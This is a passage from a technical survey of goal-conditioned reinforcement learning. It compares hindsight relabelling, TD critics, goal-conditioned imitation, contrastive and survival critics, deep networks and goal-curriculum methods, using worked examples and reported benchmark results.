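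Mixing uniformly drawn samples into each batch limits both problems. *E²DT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a decision transformer, a sequence model that chooses actions to match a desired return. Its selection rule picks varied, high-quality stretches of experience, which makes the batches unrepresentative of the buffer, so the method adds ordinary samples and applies importance weights. If half of each batch is drawn uniformly, every episode comes up at least half as often as it would under HER.

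### Deciding whether a rule earns its cost

Because the papers disagree, a published gain is a reason to try a selection rule, but only a test on the task at hand can justify keeping it.

1. Tune HER with uniform draws first, and try as many settings for it as for the new rule.
2. Before the comparison, fix the success thresholds, the number of test episodes and the training budget. Count a threshold as reached only when success stays above it for several tests.
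3. Run both methods in the same code with the same number of updates, on at least five seeds.
4. Run the rule again with its scores shuffled among the episodes. If this works as well, the scores contain no useful information.
5. If the rule changes more than one draw, switch each change off in turn and keep only those that help.
6. Compare the data saved with the extra computation.
7. Check the effective number of episodes, the goal coverage and the critic's accuracy. Reject the rule if average success rises only because the agent has given up on some of its commanded goals.

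Luu and Yoo's results show how the sixth step can turn out. They report that Hindsight Goal Ranking takes about four times as long to train as HER and three times as long as the energy rule, which puts the energy rule at about 1.3 times HER. If the cost per step is constant, the totals relative to HER are:

| Task (success rate) | Energy: steps | Energy: training time | Goal ranking: steps | Goal ranking: training time |
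|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push (95%) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Pick-and-place (95%) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| Slide (45%) | 1.40 | 1.86 | 0.82 | 3.28 |

In simulation, where steps take little time, the energy rule is the better choice for pushing and pick-and-place, and plain HER is best for sliding. On a physical arm taking 25 steps a second, either the energy rule or goal ranking would save about eight hours of robot time on pushing compared with plain HER. Goal ranking would save only 23 minutes more than the energy rule, which hardly justifies the extra computation. On sliding, goal ranking would save more than four hours over the energy rule and about 80 minutes over HER, so it could be worth using if robot time costs much more than computing.

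## Choosing the rule that learns from relabelled data

A relabelled batch holds states, actions, next states and goals, and the program can also look up how many steps the episode took to reach each goal. Learning rules compute different things from this data, so they can produce quite different policies from the same batch. A temporal-difference critic estimates a return, and supervised learning copies the recorded action. Contrastive learning compares how often a goal follows an action with how often that goal occurs overall, while survival learning estimates when the agent will reach the goal.

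### Temporal-difference critics

HER usually trains its critic by temporal-difference (TD) learning. For a transition from s to s′ with goal g, the program computes a target

y = r + γ Q̄(s′, π(s′, g), g)

and adjusts the critic to reduce (y − Q(s, a, g))². Here Q̄ is a target network, a copy of the critic that follows it slowly so that the target doesn't jump with every update. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

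Bootstrapping can join pieces of different episodes. In the 4-bit puzzle, the agent went from 0000 through 1000 to 1010 before it missed its commanded goal, 1111. Suppose another episode started at 1010 and reached 1111 by flipping bits 2 and 4. With 1111 as the goal, those two flips get values of −1 and 0, so the step that led into 1010 gets −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98, and the step before it gets −2.94. The agent now has a complete four-flip route from 0000 to 1111, although no episode went all the way.

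A table can make this connection only if it trains on the first episode with 1111 as the goal. "Future" relabelling never pairs that episode with 1111, because the episode never reached it. The pairing comes from transitions that keep their commanded goal or take a goal from another episode, which is another reason not to relabel everything.

The same mechanism can make values grow without limit. Suppose a critic with a single weight w estimates the value of one state as w and the next as 2w. All rewards are 0, so w should be 0. If the program trains only on the step from the first state to the second, the target is 0.98 × 2w = 1.96w, which is always further from zero than the estimate. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 9.6% per update, or nearly 10,000-fold in 100 updates. Training equally often on a step from the second state to the end of the episode would bring w back to zero.

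Runaway growth in value estimates requires bootstrapping, a function that ties the values of different states together, and data that don't match what the policy itself visits. Textbooks call this combination the deadly triad. Relabelled replay has all three, though they don't always cause divergence.

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, had this problem on the Fetch tasks. HER learned well with a reward of −1 away from the goal and 0 at it, but diverged with rewards of 0 and 1 when bootstrapping continued after the goal was reached. The two rewards rank policies identically, but the second makes every value higher by 50 when γ is 0.98. Zhang and Stadie attribute the divergence to the size of this offset. However, the two rewards gave similar success rates on four of five tasks with a small set of actions, so the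 offset doesn't always prevent learning. Clipping the targets to the possible range of returns, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, stops them from growing without limit.

With an explicit tolerance around the goal, a TD critic estimates the discounted return. Some implementations have no tolerance and count a relabelled step as a success only when the next state is exactly the goal. In a noisy continuous environment, the true values under this rule are zero, yet these critics learn nonzero values. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) concludes that it is unclear what they optimise.

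Zhang and Stadie answer that, with rewards of −1 and 0, the critic estimates a discounted average of the steps to the goal, counting only the cases where the agent reaches it. Because failures are left out, in the earlier choice between carrying a block in 20 steps and batting it in 5, batting would score better on this measure however often the block fell off the table.

### Imitating the recorded action

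Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) avoids bootstrapping altogether. It takes a state s, the recorded action a and a goal g′ that the episode reached later, and trains the policy to maximise

E[log π(a | s, g′)].

This is ordinary supervised learning, so it has no critic that could diverge, but it also copies detours. From the 4-bit episode, GCSL learns to reach 0010 by flipping bit 1 first. Suppose another three-step episode reaches 0010 directly by flipping bit 3, then moves on to other states. The data contain one example of each first move, so the policy picks each half the time. Weighting nearer goals more heavily, by a factor of γ per step, raises the direct flip's share only to 51% at γ = 0.98. A TD critic trained on both episodes would favour the direct flip every time.

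More data need not cure the problem, as Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show. Let β(a | s) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, averaged over all the goals it was pursuing there. By Bayes' rule, a policy that fits the relabelled data perfectly is

π(a | s, g) ∝ p(g | s, a) β(a | s),

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability that g follows the action. This probability is itself a Q-function, for a reward that the agent earns by being at the goal. A round of imitation therefore blends the policies for all goals into one average policy, then shifts that average towards actions with high Q-values. The shift always improves on the average. But the average can be much worse than the policy the agent already had for the goal in question.

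A small example makes the damage visible. Suppose a soft push leaves the block at the left target 60% of the time and at the right target otherwise, and a hard push does the reverse. The agent starts with the better push for each target 90% of the time, and its commands name the left target nine times as often as the right one. Repeated imitation then gives these success rates:

| | Left target, imitation | Right target, imitation | Right target, corrected |
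|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| After one round | 57% | 45% | 59% |
| After two rounds | 58% | 44% | 59% |
| Eventually | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Soft pushes dominate the average because the agent usually aims left. Some of these pushes reach the right target by luck, and after relabelling they count as good demonstrations for reaching it. The agent ends up always using the soft push, which is the worst policy available for the right target. A larger network or unlimited data would not change these numbers.

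The last column uses the correction that Eysenbach and colleagues propose, normalised imitation. The program trains a second policy, π_N(a | s), to predict the recorded action without the goal. The ratio π/π_N is proportional to the Q-value, so the new policy is

π_new(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s).

This method starts from the agent's existing policy for g, β(a | s, g), which removes the averaging. To act, the program samples several actions from that policy and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio.

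Their convergence proof needs one more change, which is to discard a relabelled trajectory unless the policy for the new goal would have produced it with the same probability as the policy for the commanded goal, to within a fraction ε. The learned policy's value is then at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² below the best policy's. At γ = 0.98 that is 4,900ε, but values can't exceed 50 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover the main experiments, because they discarded no trajectories.

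The experiments still support the diagnosis. In a navigation task where one goal was commanded nine times as often as the other, plain imitation learned a near-optimal policy only for the common goal, while the corrected version learned one for both. On the standard GCSL tasks, the correction raised returns by a median of 3%. The median gain rose to 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that the standard tasks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

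Averaging does no harm when different goals take the agent through different states, and it can reduce noise when they require the same actions. If the agent only ever pursues one goal, there is no averaging across goals, and repeated imitation converges to the best policy for that goal, provided every update is exact.

### Adding failures, or a critic, to imitation

GCSL also discards the commanded goal once an episode has missed it. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) introduces GCSL-NF, a version with negative feedback that trains on every trajectory twice, once with relabelled goals and once with the commanded goal. Its network estimates the probability that an action leads to a goal. For relabelled goals, training raises this estimate for the recorded action and lowers it slightly for the alternatives. For the commanded goal, the target is a learned similarity between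 that goal and the episode's final state.

The similarity comes from a separate classifier trained on pairs of states. Pairs a few steps apart in the same trajectory are positives, and pairs far apart or from different trajectories are negatives. The classifier replaces both the reward and the tolerance, and it can account for walls that straight-line distance ignores.

The feedback is coarse, as the 4-bit episode shows. The goal was 1111 and the episode ended at 0010, so all three flips get the same low target, with slightly less weight on the earlier ones. Yet the first two flips moved towards 1111, and only the last undid progress. The network has to learn which flips help by averaging over many episodes.

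GCSL-NF matched or beat the other methods on five tasks with discrete actions, and it was the only one to learn object pushing reliably. In an obstacle task, training on relabelled goals alone got stuck and training on failures alone was slow, but combining them worked better than either. In another test, each policy first received ten training updates that taught it to move right regardless of its goal. GCSL-NF and contrastive learning recovered, but GCSL never did, because its rightward trajectories kept counting as successes for goals on the right.

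The comparison with HER is less convincing. The HER agents in the discrete tasks, including the LiDAR one, used a reward based on distance between observations. HER also failed to learn Fetch pushing in these tests, although Andrychowicz and colleagues solved the task with it in 2017. The difference may come from tuning or a shorter training run.

*GCHR* (2025) keeps the TD critic and uses imitation only in the actor's objective, where it adds two terms to the usual aim of choosing actions with high Q-values. The first term imitates relabelled actions. The second pulls the policy for the commanded goal towards a mixture of the actions that a delayed copy of the policy would take for goals visited along the trajectory. That mixture can provide actions even when no episode has gone from the current state to the commanded goal.

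| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch pick-and-place | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Fetch pushing | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Hand reaching | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

These gains are large, but the HER scores are far below those in other tests, such as Luu and Yoo's. The table therefore probably shows that GCHR learns faster early in training, not that the methods differ in what they can eventually achieve. When the researchers removed each added term in turn, they found that the mixture mattered more than the imitation.

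Imitating everything can even make a TD learner worse. Zhang and Stadie compared four rules on tasks with discrete actions, using no outside success test:

| Task | Imitation only | HER | HER plus imitation | HER plus selective imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 78.3% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 96.3% |
| Lunar lander | 50.0% | 50.8% | 35.3% | 57.6% |
| Pushing | 44.7% | 54.6% | 52.6% | 66.0% |
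| Door opening | 19.1% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 88.6% |
| Claw | 16.8% | 20.2% | 16.9% | 27.9% |

The selective version imitates an action only if the critic estimates that it brought the agent closer to the goal by some minimum amount. In the 4-bit detour, an accurate critic would reject the first flip, which moves the agent away from 0010, and accept the other two. So relabelled actions seem to be useful demonstrations as long as there is a separate check, such as the critic's estimate, to select the good ones. This filter is more valuable when actions are noisy. In *GCHR*'s tests, methods that relied only on imitation were highly sensitive to random disturbances added to the actions.

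### Contrastive learning

The contrastive critic is the classifier introduced earlier. A positive example pairs a recorded state s and action a with a state from later in the same episode. The program draws the number of steps between the two states from a geometric distribution, in which each extra step makes a gap γ times as likely as the one before. A negative example pairs the same s and a with a future state from a random point in the data.

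Let p₊(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as a positive and p(g) the probability of drawing it as a negative. The critic outputs a score f(s, a, g), and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is its estimate of the probability that the example is positive. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, training maximises the sum over goals of

p₊(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f)).

A flexible enough critic can choose f separately for every s, a and g. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

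p₊(g | s, a)(1 − σ(f)) = p(g) σ(f).

Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) equals e^f, the best score is

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p₊(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

Suppose the goal makes up 1% of random draws, 5% of the draws that follow a gentle push and 2% of those that follow a hard one. The best scores are then log(5%/1%) = log 5 = 1.61 for the gentle push and log(2%/1%) = log 2 = 0.69 for the hard one. The background probability p(g) is the same for both pushes, so it doesn't affect which one the actor chooses. In a continuous space the probabilities become densities and their ratio is still defined, so the method needs no tolerance.

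Nothing in this derivation mentions a reward, but the score implies one. Writing out the geometric draw gives

p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)[ Pr(s₁ = g) + γ Pr(s₂ = g) + γ² Pr(s₃ = g) + … ],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states after the action. This is the expected return for an agent that earns 1 − γ whenever it is at the goal. It counts every visit and not only the first, so the agent should get to the goal and stay there. As Eysenbach and colleagues put it in their contrastive paper, hindsight relabelling becomes a learning algorithm in its own right instead of an addition to one.

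The critic has a milder form of the averaging problem. Its positive examples come from episodes in which the agent was pursuing many different goals, so p₊ describes what tends to happen under the average policy. This does no harm in the two-push example, because the actor picks the action with the highest score and would choose the hard push for the right-hand target. But in a longer task, a step into a corridor may be the best move for an agent that will then turn left, yet score poorly because most recorded episodes turned right. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues discard some of the relabelled examples, much as in the corrected form of imitation.

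The critic also learns only from what followed within a single episode. It would have no positive example linking the first flip from 0000 to 1111 in the stitching example, although a network might generalise to it. *C-Learning* offers a bootstrapped version based on the recursion

p₊(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Pr(s′ = g | s, a) + γ E[ p₊(g | s′, a′) ],

where a′ comes from the policy under evaluation. The program can then learn about one policy from another's data, as a TD critic does. The simpler version is strictly valid only for data from the current policy, but in practice its users train it from a replay buffer anyway.

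Random negatives create another weakness. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* tested goals that specified both a position and zero velocity. The contrastive agent reached the position but tended to neglect the velocity. Position alone is usually enough to tell a future state from a random one, so the classifier gains little from representing velocity.

### Networks with a thousand layers

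Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether contrastive learning could use many more. The actor and the critic's two encoders were built from residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output so that training signals can bypass the layers in between. Each block has four layers, with normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish. The critic scores a goal by the distance between two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The loss trains the critic to pick the true future state out of a batch of candidates.

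Wang and colleagues trained on ten JaxGCRL tasks and counted how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain | Training hours, 4 and 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, push (easy) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× | 10.0 and 19.5 |
| Arm, push (hard) | 171 | 410 | 2.4× | 9.7 and 18.5 |
| Arm, bin picking | 38 | 219 | 5.7× | 18.4 and 29.6 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 | 25× | 2.0 and 11.4 |
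| Ant, U5 maze | 1.0 | 61 | 63× | 9.5 and 46.4 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× | 2.1 and 11.7 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× | 5.1 and 24.0 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 | 52× | 1.5 and 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× | 8.7 and 46.7 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× | 12.5 and 50.3 |

The paper's headline result is a 2- to 50-fold gain. Such ratios are most informative where the 4-layer network already worked to some degree. On the big humanoid maze, a thousandfold gain raises the agent's time at its goal from almost zero to 6%. The Humanoid result is more impressive, because the agent's time at the goal rose from about 1% of the episode to 65%.

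Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With a 4-layer network, the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target, while with 16 layers it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, results kept improving at 256 and 1,024 layers, and at 256 the humanoid learned to vault over the wall. In the deepest run, only the critic had 1,024 layers. The actor had 512 because its loss exploded at 1,024. That run took 134 hours to train, compared with 3 hours for 4 layers.

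Depth was also a better use of parameters than width. In three environments, a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed every wider 4-layer network tested, including those with 2,048 units per layer.

SAC, SAC with HER, and HER with TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) did no better with networks deeper than 4 layers, and sometimes did worse. GCSL also gained little from depth, although goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, a close relative, improved with depth on the easy arm-pushing task. The deep contrastive agent outperformed all these baselines on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, both humanoid mazes, plain SAC learned faster at first, but the two agents ended up performing about equally well.

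To find out why depth helped, the researchers had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from the same buffer. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. A deep network therefore explores well enough to collect good data and also fits that data better.

This may partly explain the disappointing results on fixed logs, where the learner can't collect new data. On OGBench, increasing the contrastive agent's depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments and helped slightly in the third. Anyone training from logs has little reason to copy the deep design unchanged.

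Deeper networks did show some ability to combine short trips. In a U-shaped ant maze, the researchers trained only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart, then tested on goals 4 to 6 units from the start. A 4-layer network reached only the nearest test goal, while a 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest. A network can therefore put together routes that no training goal required, even without bootstrapping, but not reliably.

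The experiments don't establish why TD critics fail to benefit. A contrastive critic learns by classification instead of regression and doesn't bootstrap, and the experiments change both at once. Wang and colleagues lean towards classification as the explanation, citing earlier work in which a TD critic scaled better with categorical targets.

### Modelling the time of arrival

Survival learning also classifies without bootstrapping, but it doesn't contrast true futures with random ones. It borrows from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines run. The critic estimates a hazard,

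h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t),

which is the chance of arriving at step t for an agent that has not arrived earlier. Like the critic's other outputs, it depends on the state, action and goal. The chance of still being on the way after t steps is

Pr(T > t) = (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2)) … (1 − h(t)).

If each step before the arriving one costs 1, the value is

Q = −[ Pr(T > 1) + γ Pr(T > 2) + γ² Pr(T > 3) + … ].

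With a constant hazard of 10% and γ at 0.98, for example, Q is −7.6.

Training raises the probability that the model gives to what happened. Under the 10% hazard, the probability of arriving at exactly step 4 is 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%. If an episode ends after 50 steps without arriving, the agent might still have arrived later, so training uses the probability of not arriving within those 50 steps, which is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Raising that probability lowers the hazards. The method can therefore learn from misses, which GCSL discards, but it needs φ and a tolerance to decide when the agent has arrived.

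Modelling only the first arrival gives the agent no reason to slow down, which is why the humanoid described earlier lunged at its target and fell. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues (2026) fix this by training the critic on sequences of k consecutive achieved goals, so T becomes the time until the agent matches a whole sequence. When training the actor, they use a sequence of k copies of the same goal, so the agent has to stay there for k steps. Setting k to 1 restores the original method.

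With k = 1, increasing the network from 4 layers to 32 raised the humanoid's success rate from below 40% to 100%, but the humanoid spent almost no time at the goal at any depth. With k = 32, it stayed there for nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps. On easy arm pushing, the arm trained with k = 1 hit the cube through the target, and k = 20 corrected this. The required k depends on how hard it is to stay at the goal. In a test with 16 layers, k = 4 cut the estimated chance that the cube would leave its target to about 30%, while the humanoid's chance of leaving was still 43% at k = 32.

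Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared survival learning at 32 layers with contrastive learning at up to 64 layers on twelve JaxGCRL tasks, measuring time at the goal.

- Survival learning did substantially better on seven of the twelve tasks. In the ant mazes it spent two to four times as long at the goal, typically about 800 of 1,000 steps. The ant needs about 200 steps to get there, so this is close to the maximum.
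- The two methods were about level on the humanoid mazes. They were also level on easy arm pushing, but there survival learning needed only 4 layers and contrastive learning needed 16.
- Contrastive learning won on hard arm pushing. The survival agent rarely touched the cube, so relabelling produced only trivial goals.

The gap between the two agents widened with distance. In a version of the big ant maze four times larger in each direction, after training on a billion transitions, the contrastive agent succeeded less than 30% of the time and the survival agent more than 80%.

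The researchers suggest that the contrastive loss spaces learned vectors evenly, separating even those of neighbouring states, and so destroys the geometry that a long route depends on. This explanation is reasonable, but their ablations vary k and don't test it. The survival agent also had a setting with no contrastive counterpart, k, which they set to 1, 20 or 32 across the tasks. Even so, the results show that a critic doesn't need random negatives to benefit from depth. They don't show whether classification or the lack of bootstrapping is responsible, because survival learning has both.

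### Matching the rule to the task

For a task with measured coordinates and a limited budget of experience, a TD critic with HER is still the sensible starting point. The deep contrastive and survival results come from fast simulators and runs of 100 million steps or more. A physical arm taking 25 actions a second would need more than six weeks to collect that many steps. Changing the rule makes more sense when simulation is fast, the route to the goal is long, or nobody can write a success test.

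| Rule | Data it suits | Environment it suits | Goal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD critic with HER | Old and mixed data, including useful pieces of different episodes | Short or medium tasks; keep targets within the possible range | Needs φ and a tolerance |
| GCSL | Competent data, spread evenly over goals and actions | Little randomness, and few detours in the data | Any goal the episode reached; no tolerance |
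| GCSL with negative feedback | The agent's own attempts, even from a biased start | Walls or sensors that make straight-line distance misleading | Learned similarity instead of a tolerance |
| TD critic with selective imitation or GCHR | Limited new experience with some good actions in it | Tasks where plain HER learns too slowly | As for HER, or the next state as the goal |
| Contrastive | Large amounts of fresh experience; deep networks have not helped reliably on fixed logs | Tasks where the agent should stay at the goal | No tolerance; check that the agent doesn't neglect details such as velocity |
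| Survival | Large amounts of fresh experience, including misses | Long routes; use a larger k if the robot can fall or overshoot | Needs φ, a tolerance and a choice of k |

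## Choosing which goals to practise and exploring without a reward

Relabelling can turn a failed attempt into a success, but it can't supply states the agent never visited. The learning rules in the previous section have the same limit. Whether the visited states are useful depends on what the agent was trying to do when it reached them.

### When the arm never touches the block

Suppose the arm moves about for 50 steps without touching the block. Under the commanded goal, every reward is −1. The block hasn't moved, so every hindsight goal is its starting position and every relabelled reward is 0. A critic can fit these rewards by predicting −50 when the target is elsewhere and 0 when the block is already on it. Neither value depends on the action, so the actor still gets no signal favouring one movement over another. *Relay Hindsight Experience Replay* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes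 this as a second sparse-reward problem hidden inside the first.

An earlier method discarded transitions in which no object moves and learned three throwing tasks faster. But Luo, Wang and colleagues point out that some of these transitions are useful, because they teach the arm to leave a block alone once it is on its target. Their method first trains the arm to reach the block. In this task, the achieved goal is the gripper's position, which changes from the first step. The reaching policy then guides the gripper to the block, where it can start pushing. With this method, a physical arm learned to push from scratch in 250 episodes and succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials.

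*MapGo* (2021) loosens the limit slightly by using a learned model of the environment to predict which goals the current policy would reach, then relabelling with those goals. However, the model learns from the same visited states, so it has no data on how a block responds to a push the arm has never made.

Romio, Melchiades and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, also make use of the gripper's position. Their method, 2HER, is for hierarchical agents, which learn several sub-policies ("options") and a policy for switching between them. The reward has two parts:

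r = (1 − C) r_goal + C r_object.

The first part, r_goal, is 0 if the block is on the target and −1 otherwise. The second, r_object, is 0 if the gripper is at the block and −1 otherwise. The weight C lies between 0 and 1. When 2HER relabels a transition, it also treats the block as having been at a position the gripper reached later, so the gripper's movement counts as reaching the block.

This goes further than HER, which changes only the goal. A real block in that position would have moved when the gripper hit it, so the altered data are accurate for the approach but not for the contact. The second reward also changes what the agent optimises. In the sliding task, the target is out of the arm's reach, so the agent receives −C per step even when the puck rests on the target. It receives −(1 − C) per step for keeping the gripper beside a puck that never moves. The agent therefore gains nothing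 by hitting the puck unless C is below one half.

Romio and colleagues report these success rates for agents with four options:

| Task | No hindsight | HER | 2HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0% | 100% | not applicable |
| Push | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Slide | 35% | 24% | 76% |
| Pick-and-place | 7% | 13% | 42% |

Their headline comparison, a success rate of up to 90% against under 11%, comes from pushing. An arm could probably reach 11% without learning anything. If the block and the target are both placed at random in a 30 cm square, as in the original HER pushing task, they start within 7 cm of each other about 14% of the time, and an arm that does nothing succeeds in all of those episodes. The early dip in success under 2HER fits this reading, because the arm had begun to hit the block by then and often knocked it away from the target.

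The gain is large, but it doesn't show that HER needs a second goal in general. DDPG with HER solved pushing in 2017, so the difficulty seems to come from learning several options at once. The task was also easier than usual, since the block started in the same place in every episode of a training run. 2HER relabels only episodes in which the block moved, while r_object applies to every episode. Episodes in which the agent never touches the block therefore contribute only through the extra reward, and that reward may account for much of the improvement. Giving the HER agent r_object without the extra relabelling would test this.

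### Rules for choosing practice goals

HER creates an implicit curriculum because the replayed goals gradually get harder, but the environment keeps drawing the commanded goals from the same distribution. Lyu and Sato (2024) note in *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the start. Several methods therefore replace the commanded goal with a practice goal during training. A practice goal changes the data the agent collects, whereas curriculum rules that act on the buffer only change how often it trains on old data.

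*Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) picks practice goals from those already achieved, looking for ones that the agent can reach and that lie close to the real targets. It assumes that nearby goals have similar values. If the value changes by at most L per centimetre, then for any achieved goal g and target g*,

V(g*) ≥ V(g) − L · d(g, g*),

where d is the distance between them. The method chooses the set of practice goals that makes this lower bound as high as possible across all the targets. As an illustration, take L = 1, an achieved goal 25 cm from the target with a value of −3, and another 10 cm away with a value of −12. The bounds are −28 and −22, so the arm practises the second. To spread the choices out, the program matches stored trajectories to targets and takes one goal from each selected trajectory, a step that *Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight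 Goal Generation* (2020) describes as bipartite matching. The 2019 experiments found significantly better sample efficiency than DDPG with HER on a range of robot manipulation tasks. If d is a straight-line distance, though, a wall between the block and the target can make a dead end look like progress.

Other methods favour novel goals and don't need to know the targets. Skew-Fit aims for a uniform distribution of goals, so it commands rare goals more often than they occur in past experience. If the block ended up on the left in 90% of episodes, goals drawn at random from the buffer would send it left 90% of the time, while Skew-Fit would aim for an even split. Practising uniformly takes longer but covers more goals. *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (2023) drops the uniform aim and directs practice towards the desired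 outcomes, which makes its curriculum much faster. But when the tests drew goals from the whole table, its success fell on the manipulation tasks because the curriculum had converged before the agent practised everywhere.

Maximum entropy gain exploration (MEGA) has the agent practise reaching previously achieved goals in rarely visited regions, so that the reachable region grows until it covers the real targets. Lyu and Sato explain that MEGA also changes the relabelling. Out of every ten transitions, one keeps its original goal and four take a goal achieved later, as in HER. Three take a past target from the task, one takes a past achieved goal and one takes a practice goal. The past targets keep the real task in the training data even when the agent pursues only practice goals. According to Lyu and Sato, this mixture performed well in point and ant mazes and on the Fetch tasks.

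*Walk the Random Walk* (2022) keeps a separate list of practice goals and adds a new state only if it is far enough from every goal already on the list. This stops a heavily visited area from dominating the list, but the policy can overfit if the list is short.

Matthews and colleagues use the simplest rule, which is to choose each episode's goal uniformly from those the agent has achieved at least once. They applied it to the full version of Craftax, whose 512 goals range from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. The agent still failed to reach its goal in most episodes. Removing the rule increased the lead of their all-goals method over the baselines, so the rule seems to matter more for methods that learn little from failed episodes. Their method can also learn from goals reached by accident, as when the agent first picked up coal while pursuing something else and the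 all-goals network learned a rough way to do it. Later attempts succeeded often enough to train a second, more accurate network. The same base learner without the all-goals network never learned to collect coal.

*Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) uses a second agent to drive exploration and leaves the commanded goals unchanged. Agents A and B train on the same task, but only A is evaluated at the end. If a state in A's training batch lies within a set distance of a state in B's, A loses 1 from its reward, and B gains 1 for each such pair. A therefore learns to visit states that B doesn't, while B learns to follow A.

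Adding this competition to HER gave the best success rates in two ant mazes. On the Fetch and Shadow Hand tasks, it improved on HER wherever HER had room to improve, and it combined with HER better than a curiosity bonus did. However, the method requires a second agent and distorts the objective, because when A is at its goal in a state that B has also visited, A's reward is 0 − 1 = −1, the same as for an ordinary miss.

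A program can also give the agent experience of distant goals by starting it near them, as in the original HER pick-and-place experiment. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts each task close to completion and moves the start further back as the agent succeeds, then tests the agent only from the normal start. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) grows a set of starts outward from the goal and a set of goals outward from the normal start until the two sets meet. Both approaches require the program to put the environment into a chosen state, which is usually easy in simulation and hard with physical objects.

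### SUN: novel goals within reach

A goal may be rare because the agent can't get to it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two closed rooms. The agent usually starts in the first room and occasionally in the second, so the second has the least-visited tiles. If a rule selects goals only for novelty, it keeps sending the agent from the first room towards tiles in the second, which it can't reach. A rule based on reachability alone picks the spot where the agent is already standing.

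Their method, SUN (short for "successor-to-novelty", September 2026), combines the two in one score:

SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n_g.

V(s, g) is the expected discounted arrival reward, E[γ^T], which the critic learns with HER. The count n_g is the number of stored states near g. With γ at 0.98 and exact values, four candidate goals might score as follows:

| Candidate | Steps away | Visits | Score |
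|---|---|---|---|
| Close and familiar | 5 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Farther and seldom visited | 40 | 4 | 0.111 |
| Very distant | 200 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Behind a wall | never arrives | 1 | 0 |

The SUN score trades distance against novelty. For a goal exactly T steps away, log SUN = T log γ − log n_g, where n_g is the goal's visit count, so halving that count makes up for 34 extra steps at γ = 0.98 and 69 at γ = 0.99. There is no separate novelty weight to tune, but γ now determines how far the agent ventures as well as how much risk it accepts.

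Exact visit counts are useless in a continuous space, so the program rescales the coordinates to make them comparable and counts the stored states within a fixed radius of each state. It updates these counts each time it adds a state to the buffer, so looking one up takes almost no computation. To choose a goal, it draws a set of candidates from the buffer and picks the one with the highest score.

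The agent keeps this goal until it gets there or until V(s, g) drops below what it was when the program chose the goal. In a deterministic environment with an accurate critic, the value can only rise as the agent approaches. A drop therefore suggests that the agent is no longer approaching the goal or that the original estimate was too high, so the program picks a new goal.

Yang and colleagues tested SUN in grid worlds, classic control problems, and the JaxGCRL mazes and arm-pushing task, with 20 seeds each. They measured coverage, the share of the goal space that the agent had visited, and entropy, which is 1 when visits are spread perfectly evenly. These are averages over the whole of training:

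| Method | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| SUN, adding the two signals | 0.841 | 0.889 |
| SUN, reconsidering the goal every step | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| SUN, one goal per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

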